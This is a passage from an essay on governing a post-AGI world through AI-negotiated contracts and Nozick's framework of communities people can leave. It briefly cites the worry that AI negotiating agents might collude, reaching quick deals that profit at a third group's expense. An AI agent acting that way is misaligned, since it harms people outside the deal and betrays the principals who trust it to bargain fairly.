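In Coase's example, the factory installs the filter no matter who holds the initial right, but the neighbour is $250 poorer if the right belongs to the factory. Krier accepts that the initial allocation is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democracies change them. That is sensible for noise and smoke, on which there is plenty of law, but those rights give little guidance on who owns the Sun's energy or whether a digital mind can own anything.

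Unequal wealth affects the result of bargaining even if everyone has the same rights. Suppose a poor family earns $20,000 a year and a rich one earns $1 million, and each would accept a factory next door for 5% more income. The factory's owner can pay the poor family $1,000 or the rich family $50,000, so the factory will go next to the poor family. If abundance raised both incomes a thousandfold, the payments would become $1 million and $50 million. The poorer family would be much better off, but the factory would still go next to them.

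The rich might also have better negotiators. A commenter on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, warned that a world of "contracts for everything" might favour people with more capable agents. Krier's answer to this kind of worry is that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders. But a basic agent might do badly against a much better one, because agents, unlike phones, would have to negotiate against each other.

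Experiments with AI negotiators give the commenter some support. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain over consumer goods and found that different models got significantly different results for their users. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which AI agents negotiated with one another using instructions that people had written. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. These experiments show that an agent's skill matters, but they mostly involved small commercial bargains, so they don't show whether agents could settle a dispute over religion or territory.

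An agent must also be loyal to the person it represents. *The Coasean Singularity*, by a group of economists, points out that companies will design agents and make money from them, and that a lot will depend on whether an agent works only within one company's platform. Jurcys and Fenwick, in *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, expect agents to bring new problems, including collusion. Two groups' agents might reach a deal quickly because they had found a way to profit at a third group's expense.

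Krier's proposal also relies on the state to enforce contracts, define property rights, run the courts and forbid things that nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a man-made pandemic. He acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a ruler can't make a binding promise not to abuse power, because no one above the ruler can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make abuse harder. They might restrain a government that fears its voters or courts, but one with overwhelming AI power might fear neither. AI negotiators could therefore do a lot within a thin framework, but the framework has to exist first.

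### Nozick's framework and the right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework of this kind. He thought that no single society could be best for everyone, so "utopia will consist of utopias", and people would be free to found, join and leave different communities. A community could ban alcohol, share all property or require daily prayer, but the framework would impose none of these. Ramsahoye (2026) argues in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that writers on AI safety and effective altruism are now close to a consensus that a good future would look like this.

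Nozick saw that his framework could accommodate utopians who just want a community of their own kind to exist and those who hope to persuade everyone to join theirs, but not people who want to force everyone into one kind of community. A richer world wouldn't by itself make those people willing to accept it.

The right to leave also strengthens people's position within their own community. A responder in the ultimatum game gets nothing if she rejects an offer. But a member who can leave with a good income doesn't have to accept bad terms, so leaders who want her to stay must treat her better.

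Abundance would make leaving much cheaper. People could afford the journey, a house and years of retraining, and AI could tell them what life was like elsewhere and translate for them when they arrived. A few hundred people who fitted in nowhere could also afford to build their own town, and later perhaps a habitat in space.

Leaving a community could still mean losses, however rich people became. A woman who leaves a strict sect may lose her parents, her friends and perhaps her children. Her right to leave doesn't oblige another community to admit her. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that interstellar distances make the idea of leaving strange. Suppose she chooses a settlement 50 light years away and travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light. The news that persuaded her is already 50 years old when she sets out, and the journey takes another 56 years by the settlement's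 clocks. The settlement has therefore had 106 years to change by the time she arrives.

Abundance could also make complete isolation possible for communities that no longer needed outside trade. Ramsahoye fears that communities will shut themselves off to protect their cultures from outside influence. They could use AI to screen every incoming message, and eventually to design members who never wanted to leave. But if communities were forced to stay open, one aggressive culture might spread everywhere and replace the rest.

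Someone would have to enforce the right to leave against communities that wanted to keep their members. According to the survey, the enforcer must be able to overrule any community, and nobody can opt out of its authority. Liberals have traditionally given this job to the state. But an AI-equipped enforcer strong enough to free one person from any community could also conquer any of them, so all the communities would have to trust it. They would also have to agree on when it may intervene. Most would let it free a prisoner, but they might disagree about whether it may act against a sect that cuts off all contact with former members.

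The framework must also settle who has the right to leave. A six-year-old can't exercise that right, and by eighteen her upbringing may have determined whether she wants to. The father who can't bear how his neighbours raise their daughters might demand that every child learn about other ways of life, which the neighbours could see as an attack on their faith. Digital minds raise a similar problem. A digital mind could leave only if someone elsewhere agreed to run it, and its owner might delete it first. Cheap hardware would give it somewhere to go, but people would still have to decide whether it was a member of the community or the community's property.
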